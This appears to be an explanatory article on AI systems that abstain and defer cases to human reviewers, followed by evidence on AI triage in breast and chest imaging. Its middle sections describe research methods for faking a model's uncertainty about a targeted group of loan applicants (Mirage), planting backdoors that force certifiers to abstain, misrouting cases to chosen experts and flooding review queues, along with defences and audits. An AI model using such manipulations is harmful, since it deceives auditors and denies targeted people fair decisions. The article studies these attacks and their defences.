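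If the bonus is ε and there are *C* possible outcomes, the correct outcome gets a probability of ε + (1 − ε)/*C* and each of the others gets (1 − ε)/*C*. A loan has two possible outcomes, repaid or not, so with a bonus of 0.2 the model still makes the right prediction, but with only 60% confidence. If the lender's abstention threshold is 80%, every applicant in the target group goes to review.

An accuracy audit would not detect Mirage, because the audit compares the model's predictions with actual outcomes, and Mirage barely changes those predictions. In the loan experiment, Mirage targeted applicants under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted money for home improvements. The model's accuracy on this group was 93.6% before Mirage and 93.7% afterwards. Checking selective risk, the error rate on answered cases, would not help either, because the targeted applicants are no longer among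 those cases.

The bonus is needed to hide the faked uncertainty. With the bonus set to zero, accuracy in the target group fell to 51.3%, which an audit of that group would easily catch. Even then, overall accuracy fell only from 91.7% to 91.0%, because the group made up about 2% of applicants.

An auditor who compared abstention rates would see that the lender defers young applicants with low scores unusually often. But some groups really are hard to predict, and the lender could reply that these applicants are one of them. The auditor therefore needs a way to test whether the uncertainty is real.

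### Testing whether the doubt is real

Calibration provides such a test. A model that reports 60% confidence in its predictions for a set of applicants but is right about 94% of them is far less confident than it should be. Rabanser and colleagues propose a check, Confidential Guardian, to detect this gap using a reference dataset of cases with known outcomes. It sorts the model's predictions into ranges by confidence and compares average confidence with accuracy in each range.

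A dishonest lender could simply invent better confidence scores for the auditor, or run the audit on a different model. The check therefore uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The steps are as follows:

1. The lender commits to its model, which works like putting it in a sealed envelope, so that it cannot swap the model later.
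2. The lender runs the model on the auditor's reference data and proves that each score came from the committed model.
3. The proof establishes whether the gap between confidence and accuracy is below an agreed limit in every range.
4. The auditor learns only whether the model passed, so the lender's model stays secret.

The calibration test is needed even if the owner proves that the scores came from the model. Rabanser and colleagues show mathematically that an owner can build false uncertainty about a chosen group into the model itself, so the model's real scores can be misleading.

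The table gives results for three tasks that involve people. Calibration error is the gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points. The last column covers only the confidence range that Mirage moved the target group into.

| Task and target group | Accuracy before and after | Average calibration error before and after | Error in the target range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment: the applicants described above (2.2% of cases) | 91.7%, 91.8% | 0.9, 2.9 | 11.4 |
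| Income: married people in professional jobs (8.4%) | 85.0%, 84.9% | 1.1, 2.3 | 9.2 |
| Age from a photograph: white men (22.9%) | 56.9%, 57.0% | 6.7, 17.3 | 32.9 |

Accuracy barely moved, while calibration error at least doubled in all three tasks. Choosing a limit for that error is still difficult. The researchers suggest that an auditor might tolerate an average error of 1 to 3 points, since no real model is perfectly calibrated. A limit of 3 points would have passed the manipulated loan and income models and failed the unmanipulated age model. Checking each range separately works better, because averaging over all cases dilutes the error when the target group is small.

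A lender could try to avoid detection by lowering confidence less, but this makes the manipulation less useful. With a bonus of 0.8 in the loan experiment, the error in the target range fell to 4.2 points. But the target group's confidence scores then overlapped much more with everyone else's, so the lender could no longer use a threshold to single the group out.

Rabanser and colleagues treat a failed check as a reason to investigate further. A failure does not prove bad intent, because models can become miscalibrated by accident. Accidental underconfidence also sends people to review unnecessarily, so the check may be useful even when nobody suspects abuse.

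The proof takes longer for larger models. On a laptop, it took 0.42 seconds per applicant for the loan model, or about an hour for a reference set of 9,000. For the model that estimated age from photographs, the reported time was 333 seconds per image, or 18 days for 4,741 images. Auditors of large models would need more computers or smaller reference sets.

### People missing from the reference data

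Confidential Guardian can detect faked uncertainty only about people who appear in the reference data. As Rabanser and colleagues removed more of the target group from those data, the signal weakened. Once they had removed the whole group, only slight underconfidence remained, probably because Mirage had also affected people who closely resembled the group.

The auditor does not know which group the lender has targeted, and the lender can define that group by any combination of characteristics. The 9,000 loan records included about 194 people from the target group. A random sample of 500 would include about 11, too few for a reliable measurement. Using a smaller reference set reduces the computation needed for the proof but makes a small group easier to miss.

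For loans, the auditor also has to know who repaid. Lenders have that information only for people who received a loan, so they have none for the applicants a dishonest lender drives away. The auditor may have to get records from other lenders that served similar people.

The proof also applies only to the model the lender committed to. Someone still has to check that the lender uses the same model and threshold for real applicants, and that it does not send some of them to review for reasons unrelated to the score.

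A lender that never collects enough data about a group would pass the check without faking uncertainty, because its model would be uncertain about those applicants and its confidence would match its accuracy. Those applicants would still end up in the slow queue. To find this harm, a regulator would have to compare how long deferred applicants in each group wait, how many give up and how many get a loan.

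## How outsiders force or avoid abstention

Outsiders can exploit abstention too. A saboteur may attempt an availability attack, which makes a system abstain so often that it becomes useless. Someone with a financial interest may want cases to go to a particular reviewer. Applicants usually want the system to approve them without sending the case to a reviewer, although a weak applicant may prefer a lenient reviewer to certain rejection by the system.

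### Making a system abstain

Attackers can fool many image classifiers by changing a picture too slightly for people to notice. One defence is a certifier, a program that tries to prove that no change up to a chosen size would alter the model's answer. If the certifier cannot find a proof, the system abstains and a fallback takes over, such as a human reviewer, a simpler model or an emergency stop.

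*Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) pointed out that this safety check is itself a target. An attacker doesn't need to cause a wrong answer if an abstention does enough damage. A less accurate fallback lowers the system's overall quality, and an accurate one is usually much more expensive than the model. A model can classify a picture in milliseconds, while a person needs at least a few seconds, roughly a thousand times as long.

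Suppose an attack made the system in the 10,000-case example defer every case, and reviewers still erred on 8% of them. Errors would rise from 450 to 800 and review fees from $50,000 to $100,000. The total cost would be $260,000, compared with $160,000 for a system that never abstains. Even if reviewers made no mistakes on the easier half, the total would be $180,000. An attacker could also do serious harm with far fewer deferrals, because ten more an hour would make the queue in the earlier example grow without limit.

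Lorenz and colleagues tested whether an outsider could force abstention by tampering with a model before its release. They planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input carries a particular mark. In one version, the attacker could only add images to the training data. Adding one image for every 100 ordinary ones cut the share of marked handwritten digits that the certifier could approve from 88.3% to 3.5%. The share for unmarked digits stayed at about 87%, so the deployer's usual tests would have missed the problem. On German traffic signs, a harder task, the share fell from 83.0% to 40.8% even with a training method designed to help the certifier.

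In the other version, the attacker trained the model and sold or gave it to the victim. This attack could reduce the approved share by 95 percentage points, to zero. The model still classified 98.6% of the marked digits correctly, so reviewers would have spent their time mostly on cases that didn't need review.

Some poisoned models that had been through the certifier-friendly training resisted the attack, and at the strictest setting the certifier still approved 93.6% of marked digits. But across all settings, these models classified only 8.8% of marked digits correctly, no better than guessing among ten digits. The system would have given confident wrong answers instead of abstaining. A deployer who tests a system under attack therefore needs to check its accuracy as well as its abstention rate.

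Existing defences against backdoors did little. Two detection methods found nothing, because they look for backdoors that affect some answers much more than others. A third method, which removes rarely used parts of the network, raised the share of marked digits that were approved from 15.6% to 38.0% at best, compared with about 90% for unmarked digits.

Lorenz and colleagues conclude that the fallback must be able to handle the system's full load. That could cancel much of the saving for a deployer who adopted AI to employ fewer reviewers.

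The people harmed may have no connection to the attacker or the deployer. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, an app store scans new apps for malware and sends doubtful ones to human reviewers. An attacker hides a trigger in a code library that many developers use. All the apps built with that library go to manual review, and their developers wait while the reviewers work through the backlog. In another example, a sticker on a road sign forces self-driving cars to hand control back to their drivers.

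An attacker may not need access to the training process to force abstention. *Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) showed that small changes to an input can make a certified system reject it, even though the model would still classify it correctly. The paper demonstrated such attacks on leading certified defences and argues that any defence of this kind is over-cautious.

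Suppose the certifier checks for changes of up to 1 unit, and a picture would have to change by 1.5 units before the model's answer changed, so the system answers. An attacker who alters the picture by 1 unit cannot change the model's answer, but may leave the picture only half a unit from the point where it would change. The certifier can then no longer rule out a change of up to 1 unit that alters the answer, so the system abstains. To be safe from this attack, the original picture would have to be more than 2 units from that point, twice the distance the certifier checks.

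### Sending cases to the wrong expert

A system that learns to defer may choose among several experts, which gives an attacker another decision to manipulate. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, studied small changes to inputs that send cases either to any worse option or to one particular expert. They suggest that if a specialist earns a fee for each case, an accomplice could redirect cases to that specialist and share the money. The deployer would pay for the unnecessary reviews, and the people whose cases were redirected might get worse decisions.

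The main experiment used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, with three simulated experts who each knew some of the classes, though one knew only a few. The attacks changed which expert received a photograph but not what the experts would have answered, so all the lost accuracy came from misrouting. Accuracy fell from 72.8% to 13.4% when the attacker steered photographs to the weak expert, but only to 54.4% and 45.4% when the attacker targeted each of the other two.

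*Adversarial Robustness in One-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to systems that learn to answer and to defer at the same time. In these systems, an attacker can change the model's answer, the choice of expert or both. The paper's targeted attacks pushed each input towards a randomly chosen class or expert.

Both papers propose a defence that trains the system to make stable decisions when inputs change slightly. The table shows accuracy with and without it. The last column, calculated from these figures, gives the share of inputs that must be under attack before the defence raises overall accuracy.

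| Images and attack | No defence: normal, attacked | With defence: normal, attacked | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, any worse choice | 72.8%, 17.2% | 67.0%, 49.8% | 15% |
| CIFAR-100, weak expert | 72.8%, 13.4% | 67.0%, 64.8% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, any worse outcome | 82.7%, 27.5% | 75.6%, 52.0% | 22% |
| CIFAR-10, random target | 82.7%, 19.8% | 75.6%, 68.7% | 13% |
| Skin images, any worse outcome | 83.4%, 30.8% | 81.8%, 71.1% | 4% |
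| Skin images, random target | 83.4%, 27.1% | 81.8%, 80.7% | 3% |

On CIFAR-100, the defence recovers most of the accuracy lost to attacks but adds 580 errors per 10,000 ordinary cases. A deployer who expects attackers to alter 1% of inputs would see more errors with any of these defences than without one, so using one makes sense only if errors on attacked cases do much more harm than others. The defence did better in a test on Californian house prices, where it kept the typical prediction error under attack at 0.18 or below, compared with up to 0.41 without it, and did not increase the error on ordinary inputs.

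The defence also slows training, because it searches for a damaging change for every possible outcome. CIFAR-10 with three experts has 13 possible outcomes. With ten steps per search, each pass through the training data would take about 131 times as much computation as an ordinary pass, according to the formula in the second paper.

All of these results come from laboratory datasets, and the experts were simulations or other models. The attacks also relied on the system's own scores, which an outsider may not have. The experiments measured accuracy, not how many extra cases each expert received or how long people waited. They therefore show that small changes can misroute cases, but not how easily an attacker could overload a real team or collect fees from it.

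### Flooding the reviewers

Sending reviewers more cases may be easier than altering the cases they already get. Shah, Sinha and colleagues (2018) simulated this for a cybersecurity centre in *Two Can Play That Game*, working with the US Army Research Laboratory. Software at such centres raises alerts about possible intrusions, and human analysts inspect them. The simulation used a real centre's figures, with an average of 1,919 alerts an hour and enough staff to inspect 1,920. The centre could also inspect up to 28,800 extra alerts every two weeks by paying for overtime and calling in more analysts. It considered an average wait of more than four hours unacceptable.

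The researchers trained a simulated attacker to add fake alerts at the worst possible times. With 28,800 fake alerts, equal to the centre's number of spare inspections, the attacker never pushed the average wait above three hours in 500 simulated periods. With 31,680 fake alerts, 10% more, the wait exceeded four hours in 22% of all hours. This larger number would add only about 5% to the centre's normal traffic.

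Shah and colleagues also analysed the contest mathematically and found that the side with more resources tends to win. If the attacker has no more fake alerts than the centre has spare inspections, the centre can very probably control the backlog by calling in enough analysts to clear any excess above a set limit. But a fake alert probably takes much less effort to send than to inspect, so a determined attacker may be able to send more than the centre can handle.

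A second simulated attacker tricked the centre into wasting its reserve of extra analysts. The centre could call them in only for fixed blocks of time, so small surges of alerts used up more analyst time than they required. Once the reserve had run out, the attacker used its remaining alerts to build up the backlog, and waits exceeded four hours in 12% of hours. The researchers then retrained the centre's staffing policy on examples of this attack. The retrained policy let the queue grow slightly longer before calling in help, and average waits stayed below two hours in 95% of hours.

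The simulated attacker knew the size of the backlog and how much of the reserve was left, which few real outsiders would know, and the alerts came from detection software, not from a system that abstains. But reviewers of deferred cases would face the same problem if an outsider could submit many inputs that the system was likely to defer. A centre with only one spare inspection an hour is especially vulnerable, so a deployer that cuts its review team to match the average number of deferrals makes an attack easier.

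### Getting past the threshold

Other outsiders want the system to answer when it should abstain. Sometimes they can exploit a software error. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, 2025) describes a flaw in an earlier certifier by Leino and colleagues that let specially made inputs pass as safe. People can also get past a correctly programmed system by changing what it measures, as when a job applicant exaggerates on a CV or a spammer rewords an email.

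*When In Doubt, Abstain* (Alkarmi, Huang and Liu, 2025) models a game between a decision-maker and applicants. The decision-maker first announces its rule, including when it will abstain. Each applicant then decides whether to alter their apparent features, which makes them look better without making them more qualified. An applicant who does this loses an amount that grows with the square of the change. The decision-maker loses 1 for each wrong decision and less for each abstention.

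In the main example, applicants have true scores spread evenly from −2 to 2, and those above zero are qualified. Acceptance is worth 1 to every applicant. Suppose an applicant loses 1 by making a 1-point change, so nobody will make a larger one, and the decision-maker loses 0.2 for each abstention.

If the decision-maker accepts everyone who appears to score at least zero, every applicant who scores between −1 and 0 raises their apparent score to zero. The system wrongly accepts all of them, and they make up a quarter of applicants, so the average loss is 0.25.

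The best rule with abstention is to accept apparent scores of 1 or more, reject scores of −1 or less and abstain in between. Qualified applicants between 0 and 1 now raise their scores to 1 and get accepted. Unqualified applicants between −1 and 0 would have to raise their scores by more than 1 point. Acceptance isn't worth that large a change to them, so they leave their scores alone and the system abstains. They make up a quarter of all applicants, and each abstention adds a loss of 0.2, so the average loss is 0.05, a fifth of the previous figure.

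In this example, abstention therefore deters unqualified applicants from gaming the system, but it leaves qualified applicants worse off. They could be accepted honestly under the simple rule, whereas the new one forces half of them to alter their scores, and those who do lose an average of a third of what acceptance is worth. The total loss from altering scores is about 0.083 per applicant under both rules, but abstention shifts all of it from unqualified applicants to qualified ones. This loss is larger than the decision-maker's remaining loss of 0.05.

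A stricter rule could also achieve the benefit in this example without abstention. Every applicant the system defers is unqualified, so the decision-maker could reject them all without a review. If it accepted scores of 1 or more and rejected everyone else, the same people would alter their scores, and the loss would be zero. Alkarmi and colleagues do not consider this because they keep the underlying classifier fixed and change only when it abstains.

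The higher bar for acceptance explains another result. If the loss from an abstention is more than half the loss from an error, the best rule is to abstain on scores between −0.5 and 0.5. Everyone in that range then raises their score to 0.5 and gets accepted. The overall loss falls from 0.25 to 0.125, even though the system never actually abstains.

Real decision-makers may not be able to raise the threshold so precisely, because they don't know how far applicants will go to meet it. A review could then catch mistakes that a strict automatic rule would make. Alkarmi and colleagues prove that having the option to abstain never increases the decision-maker's loss if it is used optimally, since the decision-maker can always choose not to abstain. Their proof does not cover the applicants' losses.

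Abstention deters people less when scores are easy to alter. If applicants are willing to change their scores by up to 3 points, the best rule with abstention lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.3 and halves the number of unqualified people who alter their scores. But those who still do so must change them by an average of 2.5 points instead of 1, so the total alteration by unqualified people rises by a quarter. If applicants are willing to change their scores by more than 4 points, anyone can reach any score and abstention does not help.

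The threat of gaming also increases the number of reviews. If applicants were honest, the system in this example would classify them perfectly and never need to abstain. In simulations that added random noise to the true labels, the best abstention threshold was consistently higher when applicants could alter their scores than when they could not.

### When being deferred is worth something

Alkarmi and colleagues assume that an applicant gains nothing from being deferred, which would be realistic if nobody read the deferred applications. But if reviewers approve some of them, an applicant who faces rejection has a reason to make their case look just uncertain enough to be deferred.

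Suppose reviewers accept a quarter of the people they see, whether qualified or not, so being deferred is worth a quarter as much as being accepted. An applicant will then raise their score by as much as half a point to be deferred, since the square of 0.5 is 0.25. If the decision-maker keeps its thresholds at −1 and 1, everyone between −1.5 and −1 raises their score enough to get a review. Some qualified applicants just above zero also stop raising their scores to 1 and settle for a review instead.

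| | Deferral worth nothing | Deferral worth a quarter of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants deferred | 25% | 41% |
| Cost of abstentions | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Cost of reviewers' errors | 0 | 0.12 |
| Total loss | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The total is still below the 0.25 that the decision-maker loses without abstention, but three-quarters of the benefit of abstaining is gone. More accurate reviewers would make fewer errors and give unqualified people less reason to seek a review. More lenient reviewers would attract more unqualified people, and the extra work could make them less accurate.

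A deployer might try to discourage this by making review slow or unpleasant, but applicants would then have a reason to alter their scores to avoid it. If being deferred were as bad for an applicant as losing a quarter of the value of acceptance, applicants would be willing to move their scores by about 1.12 points to avoid review. Unqualified applicants just below zero could then reach the acceptance threshold. These applicants would make up about 3% of the total, and the system would accept them without review. Qualified people who lacked the means to alter their scores would have to go through that review.

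Delay can also benefit the person whose case is waiting. A long queue helps someone whose harmful post stays up until a reviewer reaches it, and it might help someone who keeps receiving a benefit while their claim is under review. A fraudster whose payment the bank has frozen gains nothing from waiting. How the system treats a case during the wait can therefore matter more to an attacker than the reviewer's verdict.

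An overloaded queue may also help attackers avoid review. Lykouris and Weng, like Singh and colleagues, propose methods that send fewer cases to review during busy periods. An attacker who filled the queue with decoys could therefore make such a system decide cases it would normally defer, including the attacker's own. Deployers could reduce this risk by limiting how much of the queue any one sender can occupy, although an attacker with many accounts might get around the limit.

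Alkarmi and colleagues tested their model only on simulated applicants, but it predicts a pattern deployers could look for in real records. In the original example, a quarter of all applicants end up with an apparent score of exactly 1. When deferral has value, another eighth gather just above −1. Real applicants rarely know the thresholds exactly, so the clusters would be less sharp. Still, an unusual number of cases just above the acceptance threshold would suggest that people are gaming their scores to avoid review, while a cluster just above the rejection threshold would suggest that they are trying to get a review.

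## Breast and chest imaging: software that clears the normal half

More than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer, but two radiologists read every one in most European programmes. Software that safely cleared half of them as normal would reduce radiologists' workload by less than half, because normal examinations are the quickest to read and reading is only part of a radiologist's job.

One way to clear normal examinations is decision referral, in which the software labels an examination normal or suspicious when its confidence is high and leaves the rest to radiologists. The German company Vara sells a version for breast screening that uses two models, one tuned to miss few cancers and the other to raise few false alarms. Vara set the thresholds so that about 60% of examinations get a "normal" tag and about 1.5% trigger an alert called the safety net. The software abstains on the remaining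 38.5%.

Radiologists see the normal tag in their worklist before they open the images. The safety net appears only after a radiologist has judged an examination unsuspicious, when it marks the suspicious area and prompts a second look. Because the radiologist has already formed a view by then, the safety net carries less risk of automation bias than the normal tag.

### The PRAIM study

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) evaluated Vara's software at 12 German screening sites. The study, PRAIM, analysed 461,818 women aged 50 to 69. For 260,739 of them, at least one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer, and the other 201,079 formed the control group. Radiologists still read every examination, including those the software tagged normal. If either radiologist saw something suspicious,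 a consensus conference decided whether to recall the woman for more tests.

The software tagged 56.7% of all examinations as normal and left 41.7% without a label. After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists found an estimated 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were about the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI support and 38.3 without it.

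The safety net probably accounts for most of the extra cancers. Radiologists in the AI group saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. That is 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women, and the total difference between the groups was 1.0 per 1,000. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have gone undetected, but the second radiologist might have caught some of them.

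Radiologists also found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations tagged normal in the AI group, or about one in 7,700. In the control group, they found 25 among the 107,164 examinations that the software rated normal, or about one in 4,300. At that rate, they would have found 36 in the AI group. Automation complacency could explain the gap, but radiologists in both groups sent about 5% of these examinations to a consensus conference, so the tag doesn't seem to have stopped them from looking. With so few cancers, the gap could also be due to chance.

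The researchers then simulated a programme in which nobody reads the examinations tagged normal. Screening would miss the 20 cancers, but the estimated detection rate would still be 16.7% above the control group's. Recalls would fall to 32.6 per 1,000, 15% below the control group's rate. In the AI group, examinations tagged normal had led to 1,905 recalls, or 95 for each cancer found, compared with about six among the other examinations.

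PRAIM is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because radiologists chose when to use the AI viewer. Some used it to read the normal-tagged examinations quickly, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because it had better tools for suspicious images. This left the control group with more suspicious examinations, so the researchers had to change their analysis plan.

The new analysis gave the most weight to examinations that radiologists were about equally likely to read with or without AI. Without this adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, and recalls were higher with AI, at 44.5 compared with 38.4. The researchers tested their method on a placebo intervention and correctly found almost no effect, but adjustment is a poor substitute for random assignment. Some of the authors work for Vara.

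The study also counts only cancers that screening found. If the software tagged a cancer as normal and both radiologists missed it, that cancer is not among the 20. Doctors may diagnose such cancers later, between screening rounds, as interval cancers.

In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, an AI system scored past mammograms from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 7 covered about two-thirds of the sample and included only 2.7% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening (26 of 949), but 36% of the interval cancers (109 of 305). Radiologists had missed those interval cancers too, and some were probably not visible yet, so clearing the examinations might not have left those women worse off. But a count like PRAIM's, which leaves out interval cancers, would make the software's normal tags look more accurate than they are.

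### Cases cleared and time saved

Radiologists using the AI viewer in PRAIM spent a mean of 39 seconds on an examination tagged normal and 67 seconds on any other. In the AI group, 59.4% of examinations were tagged normal. For every 100 examinations, those tagged normal took about 2,320 seconds (59.4 × 39) and the rest about 2,720 (40.6 × 67). If software cleared the examinations tagged normal, radiologists would have 59% fewer to read but would save only 46% of their reading time.

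Eisemann and colleagues put the potential saving at 56.7% of the reading workload, measured in examinations. At the same reading times, that is about 43% of reading time.

The tag may already have produced some of this saving, since radiologists probably read faster when they see that an examination is tagged normal. The researchers could not time the control group, so the study does not show how long the same examinations take without a tag. But clearing these examinations would also save work after the reading. The simulation had 19.4% fewer consensus conferences than the control group.

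If two radiologists each spent 39 seconds on every normal-tagged examination in the AI group, they worked about 3,360 hours to find 20 cancers, or 168 hours per cancer. Reading the other examinations took about 2.4 hours per cancer. A programme short of radiologists could reasonably use that time to see recalled women sooner, but the women whose cancers were missed would bear the harm after being told that their mammograms were normal.

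Reading mammograms is also a small part of breast radiologists' work. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) uses staffing figures from all 16 breast centres in Norway. Reading 247,122 screening examinations twice took 6.5 full-time years of work, or 9% of the radiologists' total. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would therefore save 4.5% of the radiologists' time. Clearing normal examinations would save about 4% if those examinations took up 46% of reading time, as they did in PRAIM's AI group.

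More recalls could cancel out the time AI saves. Hovda and colleagues allow one minute for a reading and one hour for assessing a recalled woman, so one extra recall takes as long as 60 readings. If AI replaced one reader, a rise in Norway's recall rate from 3.2% to about 4.9% would use up all the time saved.

Work can also move to arbitration, the meetings where radiologists settle disagreements. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review by Roy, Sossavi and Molière, concluded that triage consistently halves the workload, while replacing the second reader with AI may just shift labour to arbitration. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a study of Google's software in the UK's National Health Service, replacing the second reader cut reading time by only 32% in a simulation.

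### The MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial avoided PRAIM's selection problem by randomly assigning 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring below 10, and two read the 7.2% that scored 10.

This routing differs from abstention because the software never makes the final decision on a mammogram. It determines only whether one or two radiologists read it. If the software wrongly gives a woman with cancer a low score, one radiologist still reads her mammogram. The radiologists could also see the scores, and the software marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or more.

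The table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
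| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Interval cancers include those that everyone missed at screening, which PRAIM could not count. The trial aimed to show that AI support would not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI support, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial met its target but did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute difference as 0.21 fewer per 1,000 women, with a range from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

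Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings in the AI group. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues did not measure the time saved, as they note in their paper on the first 80,000 women, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. The time saved was probably less than 44%, because the trial removed second readings only from the lower-risk examinations.

These early results also suggest what would happen if nobody read the low-risk examinations. Of the 39,996 women in the AI group, 30,464 had scores of 1 to 7, and radiologists found six of the group's 244 cancers among them. Without those readings, radiologists would have done about 81% fewer readings than in the control group, and screening would have found 238 cancers, compared with 203 in the control group. Lång and colleagues kept a radiologist on every examination partly because the law on AI reading alone was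 unclear, and partly because radiologists reject many of the software's false alarms.

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* modelled similar triage with a single human reader for some cases. One version cut the workload by 44% and missed one cancer that double reading had found. A more cautious version cut it by 37% and missed none.

### Leaving mammograms unread

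A prospective study published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026 went further and left low-risk mammograms unread. Radiologists read only about a third of the examinations, according to Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. Their workload fell by 63.6%, according to the abstract reproduced on cancer.fr. Cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, but recalls rose by 14.8%, which exceeded the study's limit.

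PRAIM's simulation had predicted a 15% fall in recalls. Differences between the programmes may explain why recalls rose instead, but the simulation also assumed that radiologists would read the remaining examinations as before. Radiologists who know that the software has already removed the low-risk cases may be quicker to recall the others. The rise in recalls came from ordinary mammograms, while recalls and detection both stayed stable with tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography.

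At Norway's recall rate and with Hovda and colleagues' timings, a 14.8% rise in recalls would use up more than a fifth of the time saved by cutting readings by 63.6%. The women recalled unnecessarily would also face worry and further tests.

### Weighing missed cancers against work saved

Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, offer a way to count the cancers missed by clearing examinations. Their calculation has three steps:

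1. Count all the cancers among the cleared examinations.
2. Subtract those that radiologists would have missed anyway.
3. Subtract any extra cancers that radiologists would find among the remaining examinations, because they have fewer to read and more of them contain cancer.

They applied this to 114,229 mammograms from one US centre, including 864 from women diagnosed with cancer within a year. An open-source model called Mirai supplied the risk scores. For the third step, they assumed that, among the remaining examinations, radiologists would find 30% of the cancers they had missed, a figure chosen only for illustration.

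| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations cleared | 36% | 75% |
| Cancers among them | 49 | 223 |
| Cancers that radiologists had found | 30 | 141 |
| Extra missed cancers after the third step | 0 | 121 |
| Recalls of healthy women avoided | 2,444 | 5,803 |

The zero depends heavily on the 30% assumption. At the lower threshold, the remaining examinations included 129 cancers that radiologists had missed, and they would have to find 23% of these to make up for the 30 lost. If they found only 10%, there would be 17 extra missed cancers. At the higher threshold, the remaining examinations included only 66 missed cancers, so even finding all of them would not make up for the 141 lost.

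The rate of missed cancers also rises quickly as the software clears more examinations. Up to the lower threshold, it clears 1,371 examinations for each cancer it misses that radiologists would have found. Between the two thresholds, it clears only 397. At one minute per reading, clearing those 397 saves less than seven hours of work per missed cancer. The equivalent figure in PRAIM is 168 hours, with different software and two readers. Bernstein and colleagues do not recommend Mirai or either threshold for this purpose, but a deployer could do the same calculation with its own records.

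A deployer would also have to repeat the calculation at each site, because the same threshold can clear a different share of cases. Researchers who ran Google's software live in the National Health Service had to recalibrate its threshold because the data had shifted. Fransen, Bosma and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating workload reduction with an AI-based prostate cancer detection pathway*, tested decision referral on prostate scans from three hospitals, where about a quarter of patients had significant cancer. Even when they accepted more false alarms, the software could take over only 20% of scans at one hospital and 10% at another, with no clear benefit at the third.

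### Chest X-rays

Software that clears chest X-rays has to rule out many conditions at once. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 studies of such software in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*. The table shows eight of them, with percentages calculated from the counts in the review.

| Setting | X-rays | Share cleared | Abnormal X-rays cleared by mistake | Error rate among cleared X-rays |
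|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow, preventive screening | 575,549 | 54.8% | 290 of 260,348 (0.1%) | 0.1% |
| United Arab Emirates, visa screening | 1,309,443 | 71.5% | 749 of 19,632 (3.8%) | 0.1% |
| India, several sites | 1,012,851 | 99.8% | 1,011 of 3,033 (33.3%) | 0.1% |
| South Korea, health screening | 5,887 | 42.9% | 18 of 650 (2.8%) | 0.7% |
| England, East Kent hospitals | 993 | 39.3% | 3 of 500 (0.6%) | 0.8% |
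| Netherlands, hospitals | 1,670 | 53.0% | 18 of 225 (8.0%) | 2.0% |
| Singapore, one hospital | 20,944 | 28.6% | 299 of 12,711 (2.4%) | 5.0% |
| Denmark, hospitals | 1,529 | 8.5% | 10 of 1,100 (0.9%) | 7.7% |

The Indian software had an error rate of 0.1% on the X-rays it cleared, but it cleared a third of all the abnormal ones. The Danish software had the highest error rate on cleared X-rays, although it missed fewer than 1% of the abnormal ones. This error rate, called selective risk, is a poor way to compare these systems because it depends so much on how common abnormalities are.

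Vasilev and colleagues report that software cleared a weighted average of 42.3% of X-rays across the studies, but this matches the simple average of the figures they list. Weighting by the number of X-rays would give about 77%, mainly because of the two largest studies. Their Danish figure, 28%, is the share of normal X-rays that the software cleared, not of all X-rays.

The Moscow result looks best but is hard to interpret. The review counts 45% of those X-rays as abnormal, and lists 260,058 correctly flagged by the software and no false alarms. Elsewhere it gives the usual share of abnormal chest X-rays as 1% to 20%. If only 5% of the Moscow X-rays were abnormal, the 290 mistakes would be about 1% of the abnormal ones, ten times the reported share. The review and the Moscow study share several authors.

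The Moscow study was the only one of the 11 to measure costs. Clearing 54.8% of X-rays cut costs by 43.7% after accounting for the software. The researchers also proposed having two independent AI systems check every X-ray, which they expect to still save 40.4%. Vasilev and colleagues consider the technology ready for clinical use but rate the certainty of the evidence as low. Five of the 11 studies had a high risk of bias, and only two were prospective.

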